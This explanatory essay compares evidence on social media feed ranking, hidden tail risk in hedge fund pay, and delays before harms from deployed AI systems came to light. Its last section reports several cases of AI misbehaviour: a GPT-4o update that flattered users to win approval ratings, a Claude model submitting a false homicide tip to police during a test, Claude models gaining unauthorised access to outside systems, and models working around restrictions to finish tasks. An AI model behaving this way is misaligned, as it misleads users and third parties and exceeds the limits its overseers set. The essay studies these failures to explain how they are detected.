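Facebook changed its normal ranking during the 2020 experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed to limit false claims of election fraud. The paper on chronological feeds did not report these changes. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent from 3 November 2020. The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so its control group may have seen unusually little untrustworthy news for more than half of that time.

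Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the normal feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the normal feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the normal feed's share would have been 0.591/0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's, or 22 percent lower. On these figures, the emergency changes could explain up to about half of the difference. Their true contribution may be smaller, because the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment, or larger, if a surge in election misinformation hid part of their effect.

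The objection also weakens the result on polarization. If the emergency changes made the normal feed less inflammatory, the experiment could have missed a harmful effect of Facebook's usual ranking. The experiment on like-minded sources ran over the same three months and has the same problem. This problem mostly doesn't affect the deactivation experiment, because participants got their accounts back just after the election, when the measured drop was only beginning.

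Guess and colleagues responded with a letter in *Science*, which had published their paper. They had acknowledged in the paper that comparing Facebook's ranking with something other than a chronological feed might give different results. Bagchi and colleagues replied that the change in the control group is a separate problem that affects the validity of the study's conclusion. Meta told the journal's editor that it had been open about the emergency measures. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, agreed that Facebook had announced them publicly but said that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

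Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous but warned that Meta's influence over the agenda had limited the researchers' independence. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, disputes another of the project's papers, which had concluded that Facebook's ranking increases the separation between liberal and conservative audiences. The letter argues that the evidence shows no such increase overall.

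### Newer experiments found small shifts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. The extension sent each post to a language model, which checked it for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For a week in summer 2024, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down some people's feeds and added more such posts to other people's feeds.

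Among the 727 people in the first experiment, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group (95 percent interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the second experiment, with 529 people, those who saw more hostile posts ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, and angrier and sadder while reading the hostile one. These effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Neither change to the feed measurably affected how often people visited X, liked posts or shared them.

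Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison gives an idea of the effect's size, but it does not mean that a week of calmer posts undoes three years of change. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, a summary of the published paper, that nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

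A longer experiment found a similar but smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative feed rankings with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants received one of the alternatives or kept the platforms' own rankings. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

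People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These changes are small, and the increase on X suggests that a less divisive feed does not always reduce engagement. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The alternative feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

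These estimates are very close to those of the 2020 studies, although the results seem to conflict. Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations in the study by Allcott and colleagues, slightly more than rearranging feeds did in the study by Stray and colleagues. Allcott and colleagues' result had a p-value of 0.049, which rose to 0.19 after the planned correction for testing several outcomes, so they reported no significant effect. Stray and colleagues report their result as significant at the 5 percent level. The experiment on like-minded sources could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so it could not have excluded one of 0.03. Together, the studies suggest that changing one person's feed for weeks or months has a small effect on affective polarization or none.

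### Turning a ranking off may not undo its effects

Participants in the 2020 chronological-feed experiment had used the ranked feed for years. If that feed had already changed their opinions or led them to follow new accounts, three months without it might not reverse those effects.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching users to the ranked feed and of switching them away from it. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the ranked feed and 24 percent the chronological one.

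Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased people's engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policies and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political views. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

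A possible explanation is that people who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. That feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the conservative activists stay in it after the ranking is turned off. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that the share of conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than if they had never switched.

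If the same thing happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiment could have found no effect of turning the ranking off even though turning it on had once changed people's views. But X's chronological users had chosen an unusual setting, and they may respond differently from other users for reasons the researchers could not measure. Only about 1,200 participants started with that feed. The result also depends on what X promoted in 2023, and a shift towards conservative opinions is not in itself a harm. The X experiment does show that a ranking can change opinions on current issues within weeks.

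### What a few weeks can establish

The 2020 results are evidence against the claim that Facebook was making individual users much more polarized in the weeks before the election. Like a company's A/B tests, they provide much less evidence about effects that build up over years.

Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Even if Facebook caused all of the recent growth, and leaving it stopped further growth without reversing past growth, five weeks away would make a difference of only about 0.002 standard deviations. By the rule n = 16/d², detecting that difference would take about four million people in each group. A short experiment therefore could not settle whether Facebook contributes to the growth, and the calculation is no evidence that it does. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm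 on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party loyalties may take far longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

Like A/B tests, these experiments are also limited because someone who switches feeds alone still lives among people who did not switch. Iyer notes that participants with chronological feeds in 2020 saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook was still ranking. Both groups also watched the same television and heard the same politicians. Allcott and colleagues say that deactivating many accounts at once could change how people get information and what the media cover.

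Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would have a larger effect than the one they measured, because publishers and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively, and because the experiment could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. A larger effect is plausible, but some publishers might instead learn to write divisive posts that the new ranking scores as constructive. The experiment lasted long enough for users to get used to a new feed, but it was too small to make publishers adapt.

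*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) used controlled experiments to study how popularity-based rankings develop over time. It reports that combining personalized rankings with rewards for engagement increased polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. Laboratory experiments can show that this mechanism works, but not how strong it is on a platform with millions of users who also have other sources of news.

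### Well-being and adolescents

The experimental evidence that leaving Facebook makes adults feel better is stronger than the evidence that changing its ranking does. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) ran a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. People who left reported greater well-being but knew less about politics, in line with earlier studies. Like Facebook's own Project Mercury, the experiment did not isolate the effect of ranking.

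The experiments that changed only the feed found no lasting effect on well-being. Switching X's ranking on or off for seven weeks made no significant difference, nor did using the alternative rankings for six months.

None of these experiments set out to study adolescents, and most recruited only adults. They therefore cannot confirm or refute the claim in the American lawsuits that years of use harmed teenagers' mental health. Teenagers might respond differently from adults, and someone who quits a platform while their classmates stay may lose touch with them. To measure the effect on a whole group of friends, researchers would need to change the feeds of entire schools or towns.

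### Which harms are established, and when the evidence came

Each delay in the table starts from Facebook's January 2018 ranking change if the study covered Facebook, or from when Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016 if the study covered only Twitter or X.

| Claim | State of the evidence | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based ranking makes people use a platform more | Established for Facebook, Instagram and X | 5½ years (Guess and colleagues); about 10 years (Gauthier and colleagues) |
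| It promotes angry and hostile political posts | Well supported for Twitter; mixed for Facebook, where it reduced untrustworthy content | 5½ years (Guess and colleagues); about 9 years (Milli and colleagues) |
| Using Facebook lowers adults' well-being | Supported by experiments in which people left, but not traced to ranking | 6¾ years (Arceneaux and colleagues), after earlier studies with similar results |
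| Feeds make individual users more hostile to the other party | Contested; estimates range from none to small | 5½ years (Nyhan and colleagues); 6⅓ years (Allcott and colleagues); about 8 years (Stray and colleagues); about 10 years (Piccardi and colleagues) |
| Feeds have made whole societies more polarized | Contested; individual-level experiments cannot test it | No result |
| Feeds harm adolescents' mental health | Contested; not tested by these experiments | No result |

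None of the experiments tested Facebook's 2018 change. Facebook had already revised parts of the ranking by the time the academics could study it in autumn 2020, and it revised the ranking again while they were collecting data.

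## How do short track records reward hidden risk in finance?

A short record of an investment fund can miss the harm because the loss is sudden but rare, whereas an experiment lasting a few weeks can miss the effects of a social media feed because they build up slowly. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), Raghuram Rajan, then the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued that tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, is the easiest kind of risk to hide from investors who get periodic reports. A fund that takes this risk earns extra in every period when nothing goes wrong, and those earnings look like skill to its investors.

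Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools, usually charge "two and twenty":

yearly fee = 2% of the fund's assets + 20% of any gain above a benchmark

In the simplest bonus scheme, a fund manager earns a bonus for each year the fund beats a benchmark, such as the return on government bonds. A manager who beats it by 30 percentage points one year and misses it by 30 the next keeps the first year's bonus. The reported return is the proxy reward, and the evaluation window is one year. Investors want their money to grow for as long as they stay invested, so a manager who raises the reported return by taking on a hidden risk of ruin is using a reward exploit.

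### A manager with no skill

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a hypothetical manager, Oz, who raises $100 million for five years and promises to beat government bonds, which pay 4 percent, by at least 10 percentage points a year. Oz has no idea how to do this. He picks an event with a 10 percent chance of happening by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, and sells contracts that pay $1 million each if it happens. At a fair price, each contract brings in $100,000. Oz puts the original $100 million and the proceeds from the contracts into government bonds so that he can always pay. He can therefore sell about 111 contracts, the solution to c = 100 + 0.1c.

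If the event does not happen, Oz keeps the $11.1 million from the sales and earns interest on the whole $111.1 million. The fund grows to about $115.5 million, and he reports a return of 15.5 percent. If the event happens, he pays out $111 million and his investors have about $4.5 million left.

In a good year Oz's fee is $2 million plus 20 percent of $11.5 million, or $4.3 million. The fund then grows by 11.2 percent after fees, which almost exactly offsets the 10 percent chance that it will not survive the year (0.9 × 1.112 ≈ 1). His expected fee from good years is therefore about 0.9 × $4.3 million = $3.9 million in each of the five years, or more than $19 million in total. His investors end the first year with an average of about $100.4 million, compared with the $104 million they would have had if they had bought the bonds themselves.

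The chance that the event doesn't happen in five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. In that case, Oz closes the fund with a perfect record and nobody finds out about the risk. Even if he kept going for seven years, he would have a 48 percent chance of avoiding exposure.

### Any record can be matched

Foster and Young prove that Oz could have chosen almost any record to imitate. Let x be the factor by which a fund beats its benchmark in a year, so that x = 1.10 means 10 percent better. A manager with no skill can match any series of such factors x₁ to x_T, each at least 1, with probability

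1 / (x₁ · x₂ · … · x_T)

The proof uses Oz's trick with adjustable odds. Suppose the fund holds w at the start of a year. The manager sells contracts that pay out if an event with probability 1 − 1/x happens, at a fair price of 1 − 1/x for each dollar of possible payout. To cover a total payout of c, the fund's money plus the sale proceeds must equal c, so c = w + c(1 − 1/x), which gives c = xw. With probability 1/x the event does not happen, and the fund keeps xw, which is the target. Otherwise it pays out everything. If the manager repeats this every year, the probability of hitting every target is the product of the yearly probabilities.

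For a fund that beats its benchmark by 10 percent a year for five years, the chance is 1/1.1⁵ = 1/1.61, or 62 percent. Oz's chance is a little lower because he aims slightly higher, at a factor of 1/0.9 = 1.11. Foster and Young calculate the chance of avoiding exposure for other records:

| Yearly return above benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
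| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A long record of very high returns is therefore some evidence of skill, but an imitator's chance of sustaining 10 percent a year falls below 5 percent only after 32 years. More frequent reports don't help, because an imitator who must report daily can make a much smaller bet each day and have the same chance of lasting five years.

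If the contract doesn't penalize losses, the imitator's expected fees are at least the skilled manager's fees times this probability. Someone who fakes an extra 3 percent a year for ten years can then expect to earn at least 74 percent of the fees of a manager who really achieved it.

A penalty large enough to keep out imitators who care only about their average gain also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million, which investors keep if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can beat the benchmark by 10 percent a year could invest that $10 million privately and have $16.1 million after five years, measured against the benchmark, so running the fund is worthwhile only if the fees exceed $6.1 million. An imitator has a 62 percent chance of collecting the fees and a 38 percent chance of losing the deposit, and so also needs fees above $6.1 million to gain on average.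 Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund does not change the ratio of the skilled manager's expected earnings to the imitator's.

The later journal version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, extends the argument to postponed bonuses and clawbacks, and concludes that no pay scheme based on past returns alone can separate skilled from unskilled managers. These results assume that an imitator can always sell bets at a fair price and has nothing else to lose, but real managers may fear disgrace or prison. The theorem shows that a good record does little to rule out imitation, but it doesn't estimate how many managers behave like Oz.

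### Eight good years on real prices

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), the economist Andrew Lo tested a similar strategy on historical data. His hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, started with $10 million and sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price, which protects the buyer against a fall. The options ran for up to three months, with a fixed price about 7 percent below the index's level when they were sold. Most expired worthless, and the fund kept what the buyers had paid.

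At actual prices from January 1992 to December 1999, the fund returned 2,721 percent, compared with 367 percent for the index. It lost money in only 6 of 96 months, while the index fell in 36. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return per unit of risk, was 1.94 for the fund and 0.98 for the index.

Even the fund's bad months could have reassured an investor, because it seemed to have survived a severe test. It lost 18.3 percent in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt, and 16.2 percent in September. It then gained 27.0 percent in October and 22.8 percent in November, and ended the year up 87.3 percent. But those eight years contained nothing like October 1987, when the index fell by about a fifth in one day.

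Unlike Oz, Lo's fund sold its options at market prices, which may have been higher than the risk justified. Some of the profit could therefore have been fair payment for bearing risk. To find out, an investor would need to know how often disasters happen, and Lo calculated how much data that takes. If a disaster has probability p each year, the share of disaster years in a record of T years estimates p with a standard error, or typical error, of

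√(p(1 − p)/T)

If the true risk of a disaster is 5 percent a year, estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes T = 0.05 × 0.95/0.01² = 475 years of data. With ten years of data, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points, larger than the risk itself, and there is a 60 percent chance that the record contains no disaster.

Analysts can get an answer sooner by assuming that returns follow a bell curve and extrapolating from ordinary months. Lo objects that hedge funds have extreme results much more often than a bell curve predicts. The available records are also biased, because few databases at the time kept the histories of funds that had closed.

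Seeing everything the manager buys and sells would help an investor in the original fund, because the options are plainly visible. Lo therefore described a second imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which never sells an option. It trades 500 securities, and in the one he shows, it buys more when the price falls and sells when the price rises. In one week the price dropped from $40.25 to $36.50, and the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. The fund calculates its trades so that its gains and losses copy those of someone who has sold put options, although the trades look like ordinary bargain hunting. If the price keeps falling, the fund keeps buying with borrowed money. An investor with a complete list of positions would still have to work out what the manager will do in a crash.

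### Three collapses

On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by about 4 percent. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, had its largest one-day rise since the 1987 crash, according to the Bank for International Settlements in *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018). The rise ruined many people who had bet on calm markets. XIV, an exchange-traded product that gained when VIX futures fell, had been worth over $2 billion in late January, as InvestmentNews reported in *ETFs tied to volatility index suffer*. It lost 84 percent of its value, and its issuer, Credit Suisse, closed it.

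Past prices could not have revealed the full danger, because the strategy had become more dangerous as it grew popular. Products like XIV had to buy VIX futures at the end of the day to cover their losses. Other traders knew this and bought first, which drove the price up and forced the products to buy even more. The BIS found that contracts equal to about a quarter of the market changed hands within one minute.

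The Chicago firm LJM sold options on S&P 500 futures and opened a fund for ordinary investors in January 2013. Over two trading days in February 2018, its funds lost more than $1 billion, or about 80 percent of their value. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2021) alleges that LJM told investors to expect a worst daily loss of 20 percent, a figure its risk officer had obtained by doubling the fund's worst day so far, about 9 percent, and rounding up. LJM's daily stress tests, which estimated how past crises would affect its holdings, often projected far larger losses. Meanwhile, the assets it managed grew from about $450 million to $1.3 billion in two years.

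In January 2018, LJM's risk officer recommended closing some positions, which would have locked in losses that the firm was unlikely to recover by the end of March. According to the SEC, the owner, Anthony Caine, refused because he wanted a chance to report a profit for the quarter. Caine and the other defendants settled in June 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations. Caine and his companies had to repay about $4.6 million, including interest, and he had to pay a $500,000 penalty (SEC, 2025). He had received more than $15 million from the companies in 2017 and 2018.

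Structured Alpha, a group of funds run by a US subsidiary of the insurer Allianz, managed over $11 billion for pension funds and other institutions. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, the firm charged 30 percent of each quarter's gains above a benchmark, after making up for earlier losses. Two of the managers earned $13 million each in 2019. They had promised to buy options that would protect the funds if the market fell by 10 to 25 percent. From late 2015 they bought cheaper options that would pay out only in a deeper crash, which saved money in every quarter without a crash.

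The managers also altered more than 75 risk reports before sending them to investors and their advisers, according to the SEC (2022). In one report, they changed a projected crash loss of 42 percent to 4 percent by deleting a digit. When the pandemic hit markets in March 2020, the funds lost over $7 billion in value, including $3.2 billion of the money investors had put in. The firm admitted fraud and, with its parent company, agreed to pay over $5 billion in restitution. The lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, forfeited $17.6 million and received 18 months of home incarceration, according to the SEC (2025).

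The exploit at Structured Alpha lasted more than four years, but it could have been detected much sooner. Anyone with access to the accounts could have compared the options the managers bought with those they had promised, without waiting for a crash. The firm had not given anyone outside the group that job. In 2017, internal auditors noticed outdated risk figures in the marketing material but left the follow-up to staff whose pay depended on the funds' quarterly results.

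### A warning in 2005

Rajan argued that taking hidden risks was becoming more tempting across the financial system. Bankers in the 1950s and 1960s mostly earned fixed salaries, while modern investment managers earn more when they beat their rivals, partly because high returns attract new money. Disappointed investors tend to leave slowly. Managers of young, small funds have the most to gain from a few spectacular years and the fewest future fees to lose. Established managers are instead tempted to copy each other, because clients forgive losses that every manager suffers.

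Rajan noted that insurers and pension funds had begun selling guarantees against companies defaulting on their debts. The guarantees earned a steady income in normal times but would cause large losses in a severe downturn. Two years before the global financial crisis began, he warned of a greater, though still small, probability of a "catastrophic meltdown".

His warning was good, but he did not predict when or how a crisis would start, although he did mention that banks had an incentive to issue risky mortgages during a housing boom. We also can't tell from a single crisis with many causes how much managers' pay contributed to it.

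### How common is hidden tail risk?

Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, studied 6,252 hedge funds from 1994 to 2009. Each additional 1 percent a fund lost in the 1998 crisis predicted an additional loss of 0.56 percent in 2007–2008, which suggests that the funds had a lasting exposure to crashes, not just bad luck. The fifth of funds most exposed to tail risk earned about 6 percent a year more than the least exposed fifth. Younger funds were more exposed, as Rajan's argument predicts, and so were funds whose managers had not invested their own money.

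In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, Jurek and Stafford (2013) closely matched the risks and pre-fee returns of broad hedge fund indices with simple strategies of selling put options. The later version of the paper puts the industry's apparent outperformance from 1996 to 2012 at 6 to 10 percent a year before fees under traditional risk models, but the indices' returns were not reliably distinguishable from those of mechanical option selling.

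Together, these studies are good evidence that hedge funds often earn money by bearing crash risk. They are much weaker evidence of deception, because they measure what funds earned, not what managers told investors. An index's returns may also resemble those from selling put options even if many of the funds in it have never sold one.

### When buyers know the risk

Selling insurance against crashes is legitimate if the people who bear the risk understand it. Lo notes that reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, do this for natural catastrophes. They study the likely losses and keep enough capital to pay them. Jurek and Stafford's results are consistent with a market in which a few investors specialise in bearing crash risk and earn a high return for it. Investors in the funds that Jiang and Kelly found most exposed to crashes earned more on average over a period that included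 two crises, so the strategy was not simply a way of collecting fees before an inevitable loss.

Even a manager using Oz's strategy might be sincere. In the newspaper article *Hedge Fund Wizards* (2007), Foster and Young call such strategies "risky but not fraudulent", because a manager can always claim to disagree with the market about the odds.

A good track record does little to settle that disagreement. Suppose Oz sells his contracts for 15 cents per dollar of possible payout, and the true risk of a payout is 10 percent a year. His fund then earns about 10.6 percent a year on average before fees, so a well-informed investor might reasonably put a small part of their savings into it. If the true risk is 15 percent, the average is only about 4.7 percent, little more than bonds pay. Either way, Oz reports a 22.4 percent return in every year without a loss. The chance of five such years in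 a row is 59 percent in the first case and 44 percent in the second, so five good years barely help an investor tell which fund they own.

Stress tests can provide a warning before any loss occurs. One of LJM's daily reports estimated what would happen to its public fund if the S&P 500 fell by 5 percent and expected volatility rose by half. According to the SEC, the projected loss grew from 18.6 percent at the start of October 2017 to 61.4 percent on 31 January 2018, days before the collapse. But a stress test helps only if someone chooses a severe enough scenario and acts on the result. In the collapse, the index fell by more than 6 percent in two trading days and the VIX, a measure of expected volatility, rose by 177 percent, both larger moves than the report had assumed.

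## How long have harms from deployed AI systems taken to come to light?

In recent cases, people have taken from three days to more than a year to notice harm from a deployed AI system. These systems have no equivalent of a fund's price, which lets investors see their loss the same day the fund collapses.

### A flattering update, withdrawn within days

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users soon complained it was obsequious. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

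OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which has the usual weakness of training on immediate ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 percent of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.66. If they make up 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. The order switches at 40 percent, so several small changes can together reverse it even if none would do so alone. OpenAI had tested its changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

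The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI decided that the favourable test results outweighed the expert testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

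The A/B test measured approval, which flattery tends to earn. It was also small, so it would have produced few of the extreme replies that make people complain. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly enough to cause a complaint, a test with 100,000 conversations would produce about one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even one conversation per user would produce about 5,000 complaints a week.

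The sudden change was probably also easier to notice, because users could compare the model with the one they had used a few days earlier. A slow drift toward sycophancy might have caused much less protest. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

This was a reward exploit in the strict sense, because the update did well on the user ratings that OpenAI relied on to approve it but was not better for users, which is what the ratings were meant to show. How much the thumbs-up data contributed during training is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B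 results look good.

The lag was so short mainly because OpenAI could recognise the fault from the replies, without waiting to learn what people did on the model's advice.

### A false police tip, found after ten weeks

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Late on 18 July, the model submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*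 (2026).

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it did so on 8 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had known nothing about the incident until Anthropic contacted them. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

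Anthropic's transcript of the run contained the false statement from the first night. The police had no way of knowing that an AI had written the tip, because the model had left the name and contact fields blank. The test did not cover what the police did with the tip, so if the site had not treated it as spam, an investigator might have wasted time on it and the test would not have recorded that.

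Unlike the coding agent's disabled safety check, which did no harm for six months, the false tip was a visible fault as soon as the model sent it. Almost all of the delay occurred because nobody had looked at the transcript. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases Anthropic disclosed came from a review that began in July. The reviewers started with cybersecurity tests, then widened the search to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They looked for severe incidents first and milder ones, like the tip, afterwards.

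Searching transcripts for harms is slow because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic noticed that set only in August, while gathering material for METR, so the case took about seven months to find even though the company had already searched for this kind of incident.

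Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending 30 seconds on each of the 481 million would need about four million hours, or 2,000 working years, so developers have to rely on automated searches, which can easily miss a kind of fault they weren't designed to find. This search found no further incidents as serious as the four, and Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before the police tip came to light.

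The tip was probably an unnoticed consequence, not a strict reward exploit. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. But if the test gave credit for every completed form, a false tip would have scored as well as a harmless entry and would count as an exploit. The January case was mainly a consequence of the faulty setup. Most of the other cases Anthropic disclosed in October are closer to exploits, because when a model could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and training usually rewards finishing the task.

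Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it reported had "minimal real-world impact". It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also moved some tests offline, began changing its training and built a tool to block unintended actions. The tool stopped every case in the report when Anthropic tested it, but this is weak evidence because the company already knew what those cases looked like.

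Rijo points out that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ten weeks is a typical lag. The review was unfinished in October, so older cases may still emerge.

### Harm that builds up over many conversations

A chatbot can harm someone over months without any single reply looking alarming. The person may come to depend on it, or it may keep confirming a delusion. Training that scores one response at a time misses this kind of harm.

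In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis.

Detailed accounts of individual cases came from lawsuits. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son that February. He had begun using the service in April 2023, about 18 months before the lawsuit. The company agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had used ChatGPT for months. OpenAI denies responsibility, but it acknowledged at the time of the lawsuit that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones.

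Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update. The company recognised the update's fault within three days, but the alleged harm from an earlier version became public only four months after his death. In its account of the update, OpenAI wrote that it was researching emotional reliance but did not yet cover it in its launch tests. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

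In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them may have been unwell before they used a chatbot, so the estimates do not show how much harm ChatGPT caused.

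A controlled trial could show that, but the trials have been short. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published one in March 2025 that lasted four weeks and had 981 participants. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice modes, and to one of three kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. But participants chose how much to use it, and people who were already lonely may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the researchers could not compare users with non-users.

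The trial was also too small to detect many of the effects that matter. Its nine combinations had about 109 people each, and by the rule n = 16/d², comparing two of them could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.38 standard deviations. Rare harms are even harder to detect. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent, fewer than one of the 981 participants would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The British trial of personal advice was larger, but it checked on people two to three weeks after a single conversation, so it could not measure the effects of repeated use.

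Some of this harm may come from a reward exploit. A chatbot trained on users' approval can be rewarded for agreeing with a delusion, just as it can for flattery. Safeguards that weaken in long conversations are a different fault, because the model may not be rewarded for the failure. Developers may have tested the safeguards mostly on short exchanges. The public evidence doesn't separate these two causes, so long-term harm is best classed as an unnoticed consequence that may include an exploit.

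### Why some faults surface sooner

OpenAI's update exposed a very large number of people to the same fault within the same few days. Anyone could recognise it from a single reply, and users could compare their experiences. People harmed by long use have little in common to compare, because each has a different and largely private history with the chatbot. The change may also be too gradual for them to notice, and those who have come to depend on a chatbot may be the least likely to give it a thumbs-down. Relatives may notice the change in them without seeing the conversations.

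A visible fault can also go unnoticed if no user is present. Anyone who read the Philadelphia transcript could have seen the tip was false, but the model was working alone, and the people it misled did not know it existed. As companies give agents more work to do unattended, more faults will probably resemble this one.

All of these lags come from faults that someone eventually found. A fault that began in 2024 and is still unnoticed already has a longer lag than the police tip, but it cannot appear in the comparison below. The typical lag is therefore probably longer than the known cases suggest.

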